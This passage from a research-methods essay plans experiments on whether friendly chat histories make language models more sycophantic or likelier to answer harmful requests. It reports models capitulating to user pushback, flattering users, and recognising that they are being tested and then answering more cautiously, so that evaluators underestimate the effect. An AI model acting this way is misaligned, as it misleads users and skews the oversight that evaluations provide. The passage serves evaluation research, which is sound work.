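Suppose the model gives looser replies 30% of the time after neutral histories, 42% after warm ones, and 33% after warm ones with the direction held fixed. Then 3 points of the 12-point increase remain, so three quarters of the effect depended on that direction. The team should also hold the direction fixed after neutral histories, where doing so should change nothing. Any drop there would mean that the intervention itself disturbs the model.

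The team has to keep the earlier replies fixed, so that the model can't copy more careful replies of its own. Holding the direction constant only during the final reply tests the state in which the model writes that reply. If the team also holds the direction constant while the model reads the history, earlier text can't pass warmth along it. Either way, the team needs to intervene at several layers, because later layers can pick up the warmth again from the text.

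A related method doesn't require choosing a direction first. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes saving one attention head's output while a model reads one context, then substituting it for the same head's output while the model reads another. The researchers measure how far this moves the model's preference between two answers. Copying outputs from neutral Ruth into warm Ruth, one head at a time, would show which heads contribute to the effect.

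If most of the effect remains when the team holds warmth fixed, that is evidence against explanation E, at least for the direction they tested. If most of it disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because an inferred friendship (B) could also act through the warmth representation. A warm history also changes many things at once. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) notes that mediation is difficult to interpret when the treatment affects the intermediate variable, and that a conversation's many stages multiply the possible causal paths. Holding warmth fixed could also shift sadness or deference, so the team should measure those directions before and after. Raising warmth in a neutral history would then test whether warmth alone is enough to produce the effect.

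### Is the direction any good?

The mediation test works only if the chosen direction represents what its name suggests. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how easily a direction can fail to do so. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then had a user push back. When the first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%. They then searched the activations just before the second answer for a direction that separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it kept its answer.

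They measured success by the chance that the direction ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction scored 0.81. But the researchers had built it from those same 52 cases, and each activation contained 1,536 numbers. With so many numbers and so few cases, a direction can separate almost any two groups. Their validation protocol has four parts:

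- Build the direction without one question, score the cases from that question, and repeat for every question. In the pilot, the score dropped to 0.53.
- Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the whole procedure, to see what score meaningless labels produce.
- Run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, here whether the user had pushed back at all. It scored 1.00 in both models.
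- Set the pass mark beforehand. Theirs was 0.70, and the score also had to be at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

With all the data, the scores were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, so the direction failed in both models. The researchers had planned to intervene on the activations only if it passed, and they did not intervene. Testing first may have saved them months of steering with a direction that was only noise. Their result covers one position in two very small models, and a larger model may well have a usable direction.

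A direction that passes may still steer poorly. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) found directions for two kinds of empathy that were easy to read from the activations of three models. Adding the direction for emotional resonance raised an automatic empathy score by only 26% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, 8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 4% in Gemma-2-9B. Steering for the other kind, understanding what someone is going through, made no measurable difference. Jisun doesn't count this as evidence of no effect, because the scoring tool couldn't reliably separate pairs of replies written to differ in understanding.

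Researchers usually check steering against random directions, but the result can depend on how they choose those directions. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a direction for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with three families of random directions, 320 in each. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. None of the ordinary random directions had as large an effect as the real one. A stricter control used the same pairs of examples but randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of these 320 directions had a larger effect than the real one, enough for it to fail the test the researchers had set.

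That failure is less serious than it sounds, because a quarter of the swapped directions pointed largely the same way as the real one (a cosine above 0.5), and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.8. A study of warmth should use both kinds of control and report how closely each random direction matches the real one. It should also test the model on true claims, because *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found that its supposed sycophancy direction captured agreement in general. Steering against such a direction makes a model less likely to confirm correct claims.

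### Comparing stages of training

A model's checkpoints, the versions saved during training, have the same architecture and early training. If the same chat history loosens the policy of one checkpoint but not the next, the training between them is the likely reason. A team can test OLMo at the same three training stages as Dai and Patel, who found that compliance with harmless requests stopped spreading to harmful ones after preference optimisation.

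If a model takes its idea of friendship from human writing, warm histories should already have some effect on a base model, which has had no assistant training. If the effect comes from rewards for pleasing users, it should appear or grow during later training. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) reports an example of the second pattern. Chat models were more sycophantic than their base versions, and steering them along directions related to being addressed by someone changed how sycophantic they were. In the base versions, the same steering had the intended effect in none of 32 comparisons for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama.

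A team with enough computing power can also create the difference it wants to study through training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with an automatic judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the version trained for these values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often. This change in average behaviour doesn't show whether such training also makes a model more sensitive to rapport. Researchers could test this by giving both versions warm and neutral chat histories.

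### How many conversations would it take?

Suppose that models answer harmful requests 2% of the time after neutral histories, and the team wants to detect a rise to 6% after warm ones. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding a real effect of this size. The usual approximation for the number of conversations in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

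With $p_1 = 0.02$ and $p_2 = 0.06$, this is $7.85 \times 0.076 / 0.0016$, or about 373. If the team divides the 5% risk equally among the four outcomes, it needs about 530.

These have to be independent conversations. A team could write 37 histories, sample ten replies to each and call the result 370, but the ten replies share everything particular about one history. If Ruth's story happens to contain a phrase that sets the model off, it may do so ten times. When $m$ replies come from each of $H$ histories and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same history, the data are worth about

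$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{Hm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. For 37 histories, ten replies each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 67. Even with unlimited sampling, it could never exceed $H/\rho$, which is 74. More samples give a better estimate for these 37 histories but say nothing about other users.

Repeated questions cause the same problem. Dai and Patel's regression used about 42,000 replies to 1,404 harmful questions, or about 30 per question. It seems to have treated the replies as independent, and if so, its p-values are too small. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by resampling whole questions to calculate their confidence intervals. Li and colleagues, in the study that replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged", likewise resampled whole conversations. An experiment on rapport has to account for replies that share a user or a final question.

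Writing every version of each user's conversation lets the team compare warm Ruth with neutral Ruth, which can reduce the number of users needed. If the replies to the two versions were unrelated, the test would need about 380 users. If every request that succeeded after the neutral history also succeeded after the warm one, about 190 would do. So 400 users should be enough to compare two versions, but not to answer a more complicated question, such as whether warmth matters only when the assistant has been lenient. Answering that requires comparing two differences, and detecting a 4-point gap between them takes roughly twice as many conversations in each version.

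The starting rate affects the required sample size even more. Detecting a rise in sycophancy from 30% to 42%, like the one Jain and Park found in Gemini, would take about 250 conversations per arm. The same shift in log-odds would raise the rate of harmful answers only from 2% to 3.3%, and detecting that would take about 2,300 conversations per arm, far more than a study of 400 users provides.

### Simulated users, judges and suspicious models

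Invented users may not show the feature they were written to show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues assigned each of their test messages a tactic, such as flattery or emotional pressure, and later had two other models look for it in 210 of them. Both models detected the assigned tactic in 76% of the messages but agreed that it was the dominant one in only 23%. Before running the experiment, the team should have people who don't know its purpose rate the histories for warmth, distress and leniency. If the "warm" versions also seem sadder, the team should rewrite them. Several models should write the users, as in Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations.

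If the final message is fixed, the experiment can't detect any effect that rapport has on what users write. The team could add a second stage in which simulated users respond freely to a warm or a cool assistant. The difference between the two stages would roughly show how much of the effect comes from changes in what users write. The team could also let the model write the assistant's replies in some histories, in case it treats invented replies differently from its own.

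Experiments need to cover more than one model family. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, Llama gave in more often when the user said the answer had upset them than when the user only asked "Are you sure?", and Qwen did the reverse. Both differences were statistically significant. A team that tested only one of these models and generalized from it would have been wrong about the other.

The judge that scores the replies shouldn't see the warm history, which may affect the judge too. Huang and colleagues found that when a model answered without seeing its earlier replies, a judge that read the whole conversation rated its answers modestly worse, but one that saw only the user's messages often rated them about as good. Hiding the history doesn't hide the tone of the final reply, so a judge might still mark a warm reply as too lenient. To address this, Chen first tested the judges on curt replies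 that encouraged dependence and warm ones that didn't.

A judge can also be too suspicious of kindness, or reward a model for withholding it. *FIGS* (2026) found that instructions to be accurate reduced sycophancy by 22 to 65 points in all four assistants it tested, but some then failed more often in the opposite direction, which the paper calls a paternalism trap. Other errors are simple bugs. Aamir and Bin Adil's first results gave a tiny model 100% accuracy on trivia because their program searched the judge's verdicts for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT".

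Finally, the model may detect that it is being tested. When Khadangi and colleagues gave ChatGPT an anxiety questionnaire one question at a time, one version scored in the range that would count as moderate anxiety in a person. When they pasted in the whole questionnaire, ChatGPT often recognised it and most versions scored zero. A textbook harmful request after an hour of talk about a sister could also reveal the test, and the model may then respond more cautiously than it would to a real user. The requests should therefore follow naturally from the conversation and match the user's way of speaking, with the same wording in the warm and neutral versions. Where a model writes out its reasoning, the team can count how often it mentions a test. If these mentions are more frequent after warm histories, the experiment will underestimate the effect of rapport.
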